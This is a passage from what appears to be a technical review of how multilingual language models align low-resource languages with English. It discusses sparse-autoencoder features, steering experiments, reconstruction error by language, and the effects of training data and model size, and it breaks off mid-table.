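Andrylie and colleagues looked for language-specific features in Llama 3.2 1B, using text in 15 languages: English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Hindi, Thai, Bulgarian, Russian, Turkish, Vietnamese, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. Thai is the clearest low-resource case because it falls below the NLLB threshold, but Meta officially supports it in Llama 3.2, along with Hindi and the six Western European languages. Andrylie and colleagues added Bulgarian, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese because the model already did reasonably well in them, so the study provides little evidence about languages that the model barely knows.

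They considered only features that were active on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the texts in some language. Of about two million features across the 16 layers, 540 passed this test and belonged to a single language under the half-frequency rule, while 503 passed and belonged to several. Language-specific features and those shared by two to eight languages were mostly in the middle and late layers, while those shared by nine or more were mostly in the early and middle layers. The counts are not directly comparable with those of Sin and colleagues because these dictionaries decompose what each layer's feed-forward network adds to the hidden state, not the hidden state itself.

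A feature can meet these strict conditions without being specific to one language. One Turkish feature also responded to verb endings in Romance languages, and one Japanese feature was strongly active on pieces of Bulgarian words. Two Korean features responded most strongly to passages about King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet, which suggests that they respond to the topic as much as to the language. Andrylie and colleagues had a language model describe each feature from the 40 texts that activated it most, so the descriptions may not cover what the feature does in ordinary text.

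Deng and colleagues tested whether language-specific features respond to a word itself or to its context. They had GPT-4o write sentences that ended in a noun, then replaced the noun with its equivalent in another language. When a French or Korean noun ended a Spanish sentence, the Spanish features became more active on it and the features of its own language less active. The changes were larger in deeper layers and larger for French nouns than for Korean ones. In Gemma 2 2B, these features therefore partly represent the language of the whole passage, not only that of the current token.

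### Models with controlled training mixtures

The researchers could not change the training mixtures of any of these models. For *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained their own models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The share of English ranged from 90% to 20%, and the other four languages split the rest equally, so each made up as little as 2.5% of the text. None of the five is low-resource, but the English-heavy mixtures let the researchers study what happens when a model sees relatively little of a language.

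They analysed the models with cross-layer transcoders. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds its own input, but a transcoder predicts what a feed-forward network will output from what goes into it. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature read at layer $\ell$ can contribute to the output at that layer and every later one:

$$\hat m_{\ell'}=\sum_{\ell\le\ell'}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell\to\ell'}z_\ell+b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'}$$

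Here $z_\ell$ contains the feature activations at layer $\ell$, and $\hat m_{\ell'}$ is the predicted output at layer $\ell'$. Researchers can therefore follow a feature's influence through the model. Harrasse and colleagues trained the transcoders on equal amounts of text from all five languages so that the dictionary would not be biased toward English.

They calculated each feature's entropy over the five languages, both on the 100 short sequences that activated it most and on 600,000 sequences with equal numbers from each language. The first version can make a shared feature look less shared than it is, because if Arabic activates the feature less strongly than English does, few Arabic sequences will be in the top 100. However, both versions gave similar results.

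In the 12-layer models, entropy was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again near the end. The pattern appeared in every mixture, and in a model trained on the other four languages without English. A shared space can therefore form without a dominant language. Harrasse and colleagues didn't find the pattern in their four-layer models, which suggests a model needs a certain depth or size to develop it.

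Harrasse and colleagues attribute the weaker results in languages other than English mainly to what happens before and after the middle layers. The middle layers did not simply lack features for languages with a small share of the training text. The tokeniser was trained on equal amounts of text in all five languages, but it still broke many Arabic words into small fragments. Much of the computation up to about layer 3 then went into putting those words back together. Near the output, the features that produce text in the target language were too weak.

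For the second part of this explanation, Harrasse and colleagues trained the models on more Arabic, Chinese or German, updated the transcoder to match, and checked which features changed most. The largest changes were in the late layers. In the last layer, the changed features made words of the target language more likely, and their vectors were longer than before. This agrees with the word-translation results for Aya 23 and Llama 3.1, in which many failures came from the final step of writing the answer. However, the features that change most during training did not necessarily cause the original errors, and the largest model they trained has only about 178 million parameters.

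### Removing features

If language-specific features only correlated with a language, removing them would do little harm. Deng and colleagues removed a feature by subtracting the part of the hidden state that lies along its direction:

$$h'=h-\hat d\,(\hat d\cdot h)$$

Here $\hat d$ is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. Removing a language's top two features raised the loss (the model's error in predicting the next token) much more on texts in that language than on texts in the other languages. In some layers, removing both French features together raised the loss more than the two separate removals combined, while for Spanish and Japanese the two effects just added together. *LangFIR* (2026) reports the same selectivity for Llama 3.1 8B, with larger effects in later layers.

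English was the exception in *LangFIR*, where removing its features changed almost nothing in most layers, and Andrylie and colleagues also found unusual results for English. Harrasse and colleagues found that the dominant language has fewer features active on most of its tokens. They suggest that English is the default output, so the model needs fewer features to select it. That would fit Qian and Scherrer's patching results, in which models settled on English before switching to the requested language.

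Andrylie and colleagues compared both kinds of feature in Llama 3.2 1B. They didn't remove a feature completely but subtracted a fixed multiple of its direction from every token, in all layers at once. They measured the damage as perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Suppressing one language's features mainly raised perplexity in that language. Suppressing the features shared by all 15 languages raised it everywhere:

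| Language | Normal perplexity | Shared features suppressed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40.09 | 44.06 | 10% |
| French | 18.37 | 20.21 | 10% |
| Hindi | 9.92 | 11.23 | 13% |
| Thai | 16.14 | 19.32 | 20% |
| Japanese | 32.67 | 39.87 | 22% |
| Turkish | 61.50 | 77.42 | 26% |
| Bulgarian | 21.35 | 26.92 | 26% |

At the strongest suppression that Andrylie and colleagues report, the percentage increases differ by a factor of more than two across languages, although they describe the effect as even. The average increase is about 13% for the eight languages that Llama 3.2 officially supports and 22% for the other seven. The model may depend more on shared features in languages it has learned less thoroughly.

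The amount of text alone does not explain the order, because perplexity rose by 25% in Chinese, almost as much as in Bulgarian. The perplexities are also measured per token, and tokens cover different amounts of text in different languages. Strengthening the shared features by the same amount had a similar effect, raising perplexity by 12% in English and 20% in Bulgarian, so part of the effect comes from disturbing the hidden states in either direction.

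### Features that recur without having an effect

A feature can be active in several languages without having the same effect in each. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, using features that seem to start a translation. They searched for these features in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B, in four settings that combined English, Chinese and Japanese in different ways. In each model, 22 features appeared in all four settings. They then doubled each feature's activation or set it to zero, and scored the resulting translations with COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality.

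Only one feature in each model consistently improved translations when doubled and worsened them when removed. In Gemma 2, doubling it raised the score by 2.3 to 5.2 points in the four settings, and the same feature worked in 23 settings that also included Arabic, Russian and Vietnamese. The other 21 features had small or inconsistent effects. Counting the features active in many languages can therefore greatly overstate how much of the model's processing those languages share.

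In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (October 2026) looked for a negation feature shared across languages and tested its effect. For each of English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese, they made 350 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the verb was negated. In three models, they searched for features that were more active on the negated English verbs and kept the one that worked best. They then added its direction to a sentence's hidden states, or subtracted it, while the model translated the sentence.

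A change counted as successful only if the translation gained or lost the negation, was in the right language, was not garbled and otherwise kept its content. Random directions typically never succeeded. The researchers also tested the English-selected feature on Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, which they had not used to find it. All sentences in these languages were translated into English. These are some of the success rates for adding and removing negation:

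| Source language | Gemma 3 4B: add / remove | Llama 3.1 8B: add / remove |
|---|---|---|
| English | 96.0% / 91.0% | 83.8% / 91.0% |
| Arabic | 97.0% / 95.0% | 92.8% / 92.2% |
| Hindi | 95.0% / 86.9% | 86.6% / 94.3% |
| Indonesian | 92.9% / 97.0% | 77.2% / 91.9% |
| Vietnamese | 91.0% / 95.9% | 72.0% / 57.1% |

Results for the third model, Qwen3.5 9B, were as strong as for Gemma. In Llama, the feature worked worst for Vietnamese and was active less often on negated Vietnamese sentences, as one would expect if the language were only partly connected to a shared feature. A lack of text alone can't explain this, because Joshi and colleagues class Vietnamese as higher-resource than Indonesian, and the feature worked well for Vietnamese in the other two models.

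Adding a direction shows that the later layers treat it as negation, whatever the language of the sentence, but it doesn't prove that the model uses the same direction when it reads "not" in Hindi without the intervention. The removal results are better evidence for that, and so is the finding that the features were mostly active on negated sentences and inactive on the others. Even Indonesian, probably the least well-resourced of the eight languages, is high-resource under the NLLB rule. Negation is also one of the most common elements of any language, so a model may share it across languages long before it shares rarer concepts.

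### Strengthening features in Swahili

Weak activations can be tested more directly by strengthening the features that a model uses successfully in English and checking whether its answers in another language improve. Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026) did this for Swahili, Thai, Korean and Vietnamese in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*. For Swahili, for example, they took problems that a model solved in English but not in Swahili, and collected the features that were the most active on at least one token of the English solutions but on no token of the failed Swahili ones. They discarded the most common half, which probably reflect general writing patterns, and the rarest tenth. While the model wrote its Swahili answer, they added the remaining features at layer 20, in proportion to how much more active each had been in English.

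On 250 school maths problems in Swahili, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B rose from 75.6% to 79.2%, a gain of nine problems, and that of Qwen2.5 7B rose from 15.2% to 19.6%, a gain of eleven. In English, Gemma scored 89.6% and Qwen 95.2%. On psychology questions with ten options, Gemma's accuracy in Swahili rose from 8.3% to 10.3%, which is about what guessing would give.

The method therefore recovered part of the gap where the model could already solve most problems in the language, and very little where it could not. Song and colleagues chose the features using the models' test results, which may have made the gains look larger. On a harder set of maths problems, they compared the chosen features with an equal number of random ones. The chosen features did clearly better in Korean (52.4% against 46.8%) and slightly better in Thai (49.2% against 47.8%), but the random ones did slightly better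 in Vietnamese (52.3% against 51.8%). The comparison did not include Swahili.

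## Whether English-heavy dictionaries exaggerate the gap

A sparse dictionary can make a language look worse aligned than it is in the model. A dictionary trained almost entirely on English text may lack directions that the model uses for Malayalam or Tibetan, and features in those languages would then look weak because of the dictionary. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026), from Saarland University and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, compares English-only and multilingual dictionaries of the same design. The two kinds controlled a model's output language about equally well, but the comparison did not measure how many features languages share, so the size of any exaggeration is still unknown.

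### Why training favours frequent directions

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained their dictionaries to minimise the average of this loss over all training tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\,\lVert z\rVert_0$$

Here the penalty $\lambda$ applies to the number of active features, $\lVert z\rVert_0$, instead of the sum of their activations. Suppose the model uses some direction on a share $p$ of all tokens, always with strength $a$ and perpendicular to everything else in the hidden state. Without a feature for this direction, the loss on each of those tokens is higher by $a^2$. With one, it is higher only by $\lambda$. The average saving is

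$$p\,(a^2-\lambda)$$

A dictionary has a fixed number of features, 16,384 in the narrowest Gemma Scope dictionaries. If the model has more directions than that, the features go to the directions whose inclusion reduces the training loss most, and that reduction is proportional to how often a direction occurs.

In a corpus of 2.1 billion tokens, the size used in *Multilingual Steering by Design*, a language that makes up 0.1% of the text has 2.1 million tokens. A feature that is active on 1% of them fires about 21,000 times. If English makes up 95% of the text, an equally frequent English feature fires about 20 million times, so learning it reduces the dictionary's training loss 950 times as much. The first feature therefore competes for a place in the dictionary on equal terms with an English feature that fires once in about 95,000 English tokens, roughly the length of a novel.

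The actual counts in that study may have been lower. Its appendix lists 30,000 training steps of 4,096 tokens each, or about 123 million tokens. With that much text, the feature would fire about 1,200 times, against 1.2 million for the English one. The settings also list a threshold of 0.0001 for "dead" features, which activate too rarely to be useful. If the threshold is a share of tokens, the feature in the example would count as dead, because it fires on only one token in 100,000.

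Experiments on artificial data support the concern about frequency. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies, including one of a training method that sets in advance how often groups of features should activate. On data with 128 known directions, the method recovered all of them when its target frequencies covered the true ones, but only five (3.9%) when they did not. The true directions in real hidden states are unknown, so the result shows that frequency can matter, but not how much it matters for any language.

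### How the error can run in either direction

Malayalam's rarity in the training text does not affect the directions it shares with English, because the dictionary learns those from English text. If the model used exactly the same "door" direction in both languages, a dictionary trained only on English would contain it, and the feature would respond to Malayalam too. Such a dictionary should lack the directions for Malayalam script, grammar and word endings.

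The difficult case is a direction that the two languages share only partly. Suppose a "door" feature has an activation of 10 on the English word, and the dictionary sets any activation below 6 to zero. If the model's Malayalam "door" direction has the same strength but a cosine of only 0.5 with the English one, the feature's activation is about 5, so the dictionary sets it to zero. The feature then shows no alignment even though the hidden states are partly aligned. English text largely determines the threshold because it supplies nearly all the examples. Dictionaries that keep only the largest activations have the same problem when the weakened feature is no longer among them.

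An English-only dictionary can also understate the gap, because it has no features learned from Malayalam text. If an English sentence activates 40 features and its Malayalam translation activates 10 of the same 40, then 100% of the Malayalam features are shared with English. A multilingual dictionary might find 40 features in each sentence, 20 of them shared, which would lower the share to 50%. Dividing the shared features by all the features active in either sentence instead gives 25% (10/40) for the English-only dictionary and 33% (20/60) for the multilingual one, so the English-only dictionary would exaggerate the gap on this measure.

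### What the public dictionaries learned from

Most researchers use ready-made dictionaries, whose developers disclose little about the languages in the training text. Lieberum and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ran Gemma 2 on text from the same distribution as Gemma 1's pretraining text and trained each dictionary on 4, 8 or 16 billion tokens. They don't report how much of that text was in each language. If Google trained Gemma 2 on more text in some languages than it used for Gemma 1, the model could have learned those languages better than the dictionaries cover them.

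This mismatch should be smaller in the successor, *Gemma Scope 2*. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained its dictionaries on text from the same distribution as the pretraining text of Gemma 3, the model they studied. For the versions of Gemma 3 that Google had trained to follow instructions, they continued training the dictionaries on chat data consisting of user prompts from two public collections and the model's own replies. Matching the model's text removes one source of error, but frequent and rare directions still compete, because a language that makes up 0.1% of the model's text also makes up 0.1% of the dictionary's.

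*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) presents 256 dictionaries for the layers and sublayers of Llama 3.1 8B, with about 32,000 or 128,000 features each. *Multilingual Steering by Design* describes the text used to train these dictionaries as English-skewed. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers several Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Its conclusion mentions a unified training pipeline but not the languages of the training text.

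Gemma Scope allows a test of whether Malayalam directions lose out because features are scarce. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, it has dictionaries of seven sizes, from 16,384 to about a million features, all trained on the same kind of text. If scarcity is the cause, more Malayalam directions should appear in the wider dictionaries. Sin and colleagues measured their activation gap in this model with the narrowest size, 16,384 features. Researchers could repeat the measurement with the million-feature dictionaries for layers 5, 12 and 19. They would need to compare the results carefully, because wide dictionaries often split one broad feature into several narrow ones, in English as well. According to He and colleagues, such splitting also turns up new features.

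### The same design with different text

*Multilingual Steering by Design* isolates the effect of the training text. For both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, it compares dictionaries trained on English Wikipedia with dictionaries trained on equal shares of Wikipedia text in 21 languages. The type of autoencoder, its size, the number of training steps and the other settings were the same. The 21 languages were mostly European, with Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Turkish and Tibetan. Probably only Tibetan and Maltese have little digital text.

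They used the dictionaries to change the language a model writes in. For each language, they encoded FLORES-200 sentences and calculated each feature's average activation, then subtracted its average over all the other languages to get a list of differences $w$. They then gave the model an English sentence with an instruction in one language, such as German, to translate it. As it translated, they added a multiple $\alpha$ of $w$ for another language, such as Arabic, to the feature activations and checked whether the translation came out in Arabic. They averaged the results over all pairs of 20 languages.

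For each model, the table shows the layer where their own dictionaries worked best overall. "Right language" is the percentage of outputs that an automatic classifier identified as being in the intended language. SpBLEU measures overlap with a reference translation, and COMET estimates whether the meaning is correct. Both go up to 100.

| Model and layer | Dictionary | Right language | SpBLEU | COMET |
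|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 14 | 21 languages | 54.4% | 24.8 | 73.6 |
| | English only | 52.2% | 24.9 | 73.2 |
| | Gemma Scope | 45.0% | 15.7 | 61.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 21 languages | 57.0% | 22.5 | 73.3 |
| | English only | 60.9% | 21.0 | 71.6 |
| | Llama Scope | 0.1% | 0.0 | 2.7 |

The study concludes that the multilingual dictionaries consistently outperformed the English-only ones, both in producing the right language and in quality, but its detailed results are more mixed. In Llama, translation quality was usually higher with the multilingual dictionaries, but the English-only ones produced the right language more often at layers 6, 13 and 15. In Gemma, the multilingual dictionaries had a small advantage on most measures.

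The two ready-made suites did much worse than the English-only dictionaries at these layers. Too much English in their training text cannot be the main reason, because the better-performing dictionaries were trained only on English. The design of the dictionaries, their number of active features, or the fixed steering strength may matter more. The researchers suggest that the design contributed to Llama Scope's failure.

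### Why steering is a poor test of the gap

The steering method explains why an English-only dictionary can do so well. After changing the feature activations, the researchers rebuilt the hidden state and added back the part that the dictionary had failed to reconstruct. This step prevents reconstruction errors from damaging the output. With decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$, the new hidden state is

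$$h'=h+\alpha\,W_{\text{dec}}\,w$$

Because $w$ is a difference between average activations, multiplying it by the decoder matrix gives a difference between average reconstructions:

$$W_{\text{dec}}\,w=\text{mean}(\hat h_{\text{target}})-\text{mean}(\hat h_{\text{others}})$$

The method adds one constant vector to every token, which is the dictionary's version of a language offset. If either kind of dictionary were perfect, this vector would equal the difference between the raw averages. An English-only dictionary can approximate this difference by combining many English features, even if none of them represents Arabic. In the test, the English-only dictionaries preserved a language's average position about as well as the multilingual ones did, but the test does not show whether they preserved the meaning of individual sentences.

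Using dictionary features can still work much worse than using raw hidden states. Lamsiyah and colleagues point to results from *CLaS-Bench* for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, where adding the raw difference of means scored 84.5 out of 100 and the same method with dictionary features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers (20 and 25), so the dictionary may not account for the whole drop.

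Tibetan and Maltese matter most here, but they are only two of the 20 languages, so even a large benefit for them would hardly change the averages. The study plots results for individual languages, but it does not break down reconstruction error, dead features or the share of common features by language.

### Reconstruction error by language

Reconstruction error is the most direct sign that a dictionary lacks directions, but an average over all text can hide a failure in one language. Lieberum and colleagues evaluated most of their dictionaries on 2,048 sequences from the same distribution as the training text, so a language with 0.1% of that text would contribute about two sequences. One of their measures, the fraction of variance unexplained, is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for a dictionary that does no better than always returning the average hidden state. If this language scored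 1 and all other text scored 0.15, the overall score would rise only from 0.15 to about 0.151.

A version for each language $\ell$ would avoid this problem:

$$\text{FVU}_\ell=\frac{\sum_i\lVert h_i-\hat h_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i\lVert h_i-\bar h_\ell\rVert^2}$$

The sums run over tokens in that language, and $\bar h_\ell$ is their average hidden state. Because the denominator uses this average, a dictionary gets no credit for reproducing only the language offset.

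Qian and Scherrer measured reconstruction in three suites while studying how models choose an output language. Their score is 1 minus the length of the error divided by the length of the hidden state, measured at the last token of the prompt:

| Dictionaries | Model | Features | Score across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 4B | 262,000 | 0.90 to 0.96 |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3.5-9B | 65,536 | 0.45 to 0.73 |
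| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | 131,072 | 0.26 to 0.55 |

The scores do not isolate the effect of the training text, because the suites also differ in size and in the number of active features per token (about 100 to 150 for Gemma, 50 for the other two). Qian and Scherrer also do not split the scores by language. The scores do show how much a dictionary can miss, since at a score of 0.26 the error is 74% as long as the hidden state. Qian and Scherrer found no feature in Llama Scope that belonged exclusively to one language, and they did not try to switch the output language with Llama Scope. They treat the lack of such features as a limit of the dictionary, not as evidence about the model.

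Even a moderate score can be misleading, because hidden states point in similar directions. If the component common to all sentences is three times as long as the distinctive one, a dictionary that reproduces only the common component scores 0.68, even though it loses everything that distinguishes one sentence from another.

A good score does not guarantee useful features either. In Qian and Scherrer's experiments on Gemma 3 4B, copying whole hidden states at the layer where the English default appears turned 76% to 97% of the outputs into English. When they instead added or removed the dictionary features they had linked to the languages, the share stayed at 0% to 5%. The 50 most relevant features accounted for only about half of the direction that causes the switch. A model can therefore use a direction that no small set of features captures, even for English, so poor coverage of Malayalam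 is only one possible reason for a missing Malayalam feature.

A dictionary can also miss features that are not rare. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two features that point in opposite directions and are active at strengths of 1.0 and 0.8. The hidden state contains only the difference, so the dictionary's activations are 0.2 for the first feature and 0 for the second. The paper's theory assumes all features are equally likely to be active, so it cannot show that the features of a low-resource language are affected more.

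A large error in Malayalam could also come from the encoder. It calculates all activations in one step, which Lamsiyah and colleagues note can be less accurate than searching for the best combination of features for each hidden state. Researchers could keep the dictionary's directions fixed and run such a search on Malayalam hidden states. A sharp drop in error would show that the dictionary had the needed directions but the encoder was not selecting them, while little change would mean the directions were probably missing.

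### The deciding comparison

To find out whether the dictionary creates the gap, researchers would have to compare languages in the raw hidden states and again through two dictionaries that differ only in their training text. The following steps would do this:

1. Choose low-resource languages and, for comparison, high-resource ones. Run the same parallel sentences through the model in every language.
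2. In the raw hidden states, measure retrieval accuracy against English after centring.
3. Encode the same hidden states with an English-only and a multilingual dictionary. For each sentence, divide the number of features active in both languages by the number active in either, and subtract the same ratio for unrelated sentences.
4. Calculate $\text{FVU}_\ell$ for every language under both dictionaries.
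5. Repeat the third and fourth steps with dictionaries trained from a different random starting point, because two training runs on the same text also produce different features.

The combination of results would point to an explanation:

| Raw hidden states | Overlap, English-only dictionary | Overlap, multilingual dictionary | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to English | low | high | The English-only dictionary created the gap |
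| close to English | low | low | The features differ in ways that the raw measure misses, or both dictionaries are poor |
| far from English | low | low | The model aligns the language badly |
| far from English | low | high | The raw measure is at fault, for example because centring left a rotation |

In the second case, $\text{FVU}_\ell$ would help separate the two explanations, since a poor dictionary leaves a large error. The multilingual dictionary can also bias the comparison, by making the overlap too low. With more Malayalam text, training may produce separate "door" features for Malayalam and English even if the model uses nearly the same direction for both. Researchers could check for this by looking for pairs of features with almost identical directions.

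### How far the existing results go

Sin and colleagues made part of this comparison by measuring both cosine similarity and feature activations in Gemma-2-2B. They used only one dictionary at each layer, so they could not tell whether the low activations in Marathi and Malayalam came from the model, the dictionary or their choice of phrases.

Harrasse and colleagues balanced the languages in their transcoders' training text and still found the most sharing between languages in the middle layers. This is the best evidence that the broad pattern does not depend on English-heavy dictionaries. However, they did not study a low-resource language or train an English-only version for comparison.

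*Multilingual Steering by Design* applies one measure both to raw hidden states and to dictionary features. For each language, the researchers subtracted the average of all the other languages from its own average, which gave one vector per language. They then calculated the correlations between the $N$ vectors and defined separability as

$$s=1-\frac{\lambda_{\max}}{N}$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. In Llama 3.1 8B, separability was lower in Llama Scope's features than in the raw hidden states at every layer. The researchers suggest that English-skewed text and the design of the dictionaries erased differences between languages.

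However, each language's vector is its difference from the other languages, so the vectors cannot all point the same way. Low separability means that they lie along one line, with some languages at each end. If ten languages had the vector $u$ and ten had $-u$, separability would be 0, although the two groups would be far apart. Llama Scope may have reduced many differences between languages to a single contrast, such as English against the rest. This would be a distortion, but a different one from exaggerating the gap for low-resource languages.

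Nguyen and colleagues, in their study of negation, provide another partial comparison because they steered the same models with raw directions and with dictionary features. They obtained the raw direction in each language by averaging the difference between the hidden states of negated and non-negated sentences. The table compares the success rates of these directions with those of the English-selected dictionary feature:

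| Model | Method | English: add / remove | Vietnamese: add / remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Raw direction | 98.0% / 88.0% | 83.0% / 95.9% |
| | Gemma Scope 2 feature | 96.0% / 91.0% | 91.0% / 95.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Raw direction | 94.9% / 91.0% | 86.0% / 74.5% |
| | Llama Scope feature | 83.8% / 91.0% | 72.0% / 57.1% |

In Gemma, Vietnamese did at least as well with the dictionary feature as with the raw direction. In Llama, the gap between English and Vietnamese in removing negation grew from 16.5 points with the raw direction to 33.9 with the feature. An English-skewed dictionary could have widened the gap, but so could Llama Scope's poor reconstruction. The comparison also favours the raw method, because Nguyen and colleagues chose its direction and strength separately for each language. Vietnamese has plenty of text, so the effect may differ in a language with less, such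 as Malayalam.

None of these four studies passes the full test, but its most compute-intensive part is already done. The Saarland and DFKI researchers have released both sets of dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and training one took about three hours on a single GPU. Tibetan and Maltese were in the multilingual set, and FLORES-200 has test sentences in both. Malayalam would be useful to add because neither set included it. If the multilingual dictionaries also reconstructed Malayalam better than the English-only ones, text in other languages would be enough to reduce the error. If they did not, each low-resource language would need its own text in the training data.

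## Training data, model size and the alignment gap

A poor dictionary can exaggerate the gap, but the gap also appears in retrieval tests on raw hidden states, so at least part of it lies in the models. Newer models usually have more parameters, more training text overall and more text in each language, and these changes may affect that part of the gap differently. The evidence suggests that a language aligns well once a model has enough training text in it. Larger models do better in all languages, by roughly similar amounts, but extra size seems to help little in languages with almost no training text.

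### Parameters, total text and text in the language

If a model learns from $D$ tokens in total, and a language has the share $s_\ell$ of them, the model sees

$$D_\ell = s_\ell\,D$$

tokens of that language. A language with 0.01% of the text has 200 million tokens in a collection of 2 trillion, and 1.5 billion in a collection of 15 trillion. Its share is the same, but the model has seven and a half times as much to learn from. The share may also matter in its own right, because all languages use the same parameters and the same vocabulary.

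Most comparisons that researchers describe as tests of "scale" change more than one of these quantities:

| Comparison | Parameters | Total text | Text in the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B and Llama 3.1 8B | nearly equal | much more | more |
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | about 9 times as many | same | same |
| Early and late snapshots of EuroLLM-1.7B | equal | grows | grows |
| Single-language models with 100 MB and 1,000 MB of text | equal | 10 times as much | 10 times as much |

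The first row shows how much a model can improve without getting larger. On the reading test Belebele, where guessing scores 25%, Llama 1 7B averaged 27.6% in languages other than English and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 57.1%, according to Kargaran and colleagues. Meta changed both the tokeniser and the training text between these versions, so the gain cannot be attributed to the text alone. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B also differ in both, so it is unclear why Gemma aligns Amharic so much better at a similar size.

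### One model for each language

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* removes competition between languages by using the Goldfish models, each trained on text in a single language. Every model has 12 layers and 125 million parameters and was trained on 1,000 MB of text, adjusted because some scripts need more bytes for the same content. The models share no parameters, vocabulary or training text.

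The researchers ran FLORES-200 sentences through the English model and their translations through another model, and compared the CKA score with a shuffled baseline. These are the results in the middle layer for four languages that they class as low-resource:

| English paired with | CKA, true translations | CKA, shuffled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagalog | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| Swahili | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
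| Northern Uzbek | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Amharic | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

In the last layer, the differences ranged from 0.39 to 0.58, compared with 0.62 for English and French and 0.59 for English and Chinese. All four languages were below those two pairs, but only Amharic was far below. Its score for true translations was as high as those of the other languages, but its shuffled baseline was much higher. CKA between unrelated vectors rises with the number of directions along which they vary, so the higher baseline may only mean that the Amharic states vary along more directions.

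When text and model size are equal, Swahili representations are about as similar to English ones as Chinese representations are. Nothing about Swahili itself seems to prevent alignment, so the amount of text is a more likely cause of the weak scores in multilingual models. A second experiment supports this explanation. For nine high-resource languages, average CKA between models rose at every step from 5 to 10, 100 and 1,000 MB of text, while the shuffled baseline stayed low. The models trained on 5 and 10 MB have only 39 million parameters, so the step from 10 to 100 MB also tripled model size. Only the amount of text changed in the other two steps.

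Alignment varied between language pairs even when the amount of training data was equal. Across the 36 pairs of high-resource languages, CKA fell as the grammars of the two languages became more different (a rank correlation of −0.64). It correlated more weakly with the models' prediction error on their own languages (−0.43). CKA was 0.64 between Chinese and Arabic, which both have plenty of text, and 0.82 between English and German. Some of the alignment gap may therefore remain for a low-resource language that is very different from English, even if its text becomes plentiful.

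The four low-resource results are also limited evidence, partly because 1,000 MB is a lot of text for a low-resource language. The amount of text available in languages such as Bambara or Jinghpaw is probably closer to what the smallest Goldfish models were trained on. The researchers did not test how alignment grows with data in any low-resource language.

Stray English in the training text could also explain the alignment. The researchers sampled 5,000 lines of each collection and found that 1.54% of the Swahili lines were English. At that rate, the Swahili collection would contain about 15 MB of English, three times the total text used to train the smallest models. The Uzbek share was 0.18%, or about 2 MB, yet Uzbek aligned almost as well as Swahili, so stray English is unlikely to be the main cause.

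The largest limitation is how much the result implies about a single multilingual model. CKA ignores rotations, so two models can score highly even if neither can use the other's hidden states. For the nine high-resource languages, the researchers fitted a rotation on parallel sentences, which raised retrieval accuracy between models from 0.2% to 88.7%. They then inserted rotated states from the English model into the German one, in prompts about capital cities. This made the capital from the English prompt more probable in 85% of cases, compared with 98% for the German model's own states and about half for random ones. The measure is generous because it counts any rise in probability, but it shows that the rotated states carry usable facts.

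They did not repeat these tests for the four low-resource languages. Even if a rotation worked equally well for Swahili, a multilingual model would have to learn the equivalent during training, without anyone fitting it on parallel sentences. Swahili would also make up a tiny fraction of the model's training text and share a vocabulary designed mostly around other languages. The Goldfish result shows that a model can learn the arrangement of meanings from 1,000 MB of text. It does not show whether a multilingual model trained on 1,000 MB of Swahili among trillions of English tokens learns that arrangement and aligns it with those of its other languages.

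### When shared concepts appear in EuroLLM

The 26 snapshots of EuroLLM-1.7B offer more direct evidence on that question, because they let Körner and colleagues follow one multilingual model through training. English made up half of the text at first, Spanish and French about 6% each, Chinese 3 to 4%, Russian and Polish 2 to 3%, and Estonian and Finnish about 1%. The whole run covered 4 trillion tokens, so even 1% is about 40 billion, far more than any Goldfish model was trained on.

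Inserting concepts averaged over languages worked from early in training, whereas it should have failed in the early snapshots if the model first built separate concepts for each language and merged them later. As a strong comparison, Körner and colleagues also inserted states from prompts in which the model only copied an English word. For answers in English, these states worked best at first, though the averages were not far behind. For answers in Chinese or Russian, the averages did as well or better. The researchers conclude that language-specific concepts do not clearly precede shared ones.

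Inserting the averaged states improved translation most into English, less into Chinese and least into Russian, the same order as the amount of text in each language. Word frequency also mattered. The model translated the most common concepts correctly early in training, but it almost never got some of the rarest right, even with the averaged states. It may fail in the same way on most of the vocabulary of a low-resource language.

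The most practical finding comes from the last tenth of the training run, when EuroLLM's developers changed the mixture:

| | First 90% of training | Last 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 3.6 trillion | 0.4 trillion |
| English | 50% | 32.5% |
| Web text | 77% | 46.6% |
| Wikipedia, books and other high-quality text | 9% | 34.4% |
| Translated text | mostly paired with English | aligned across many languages |

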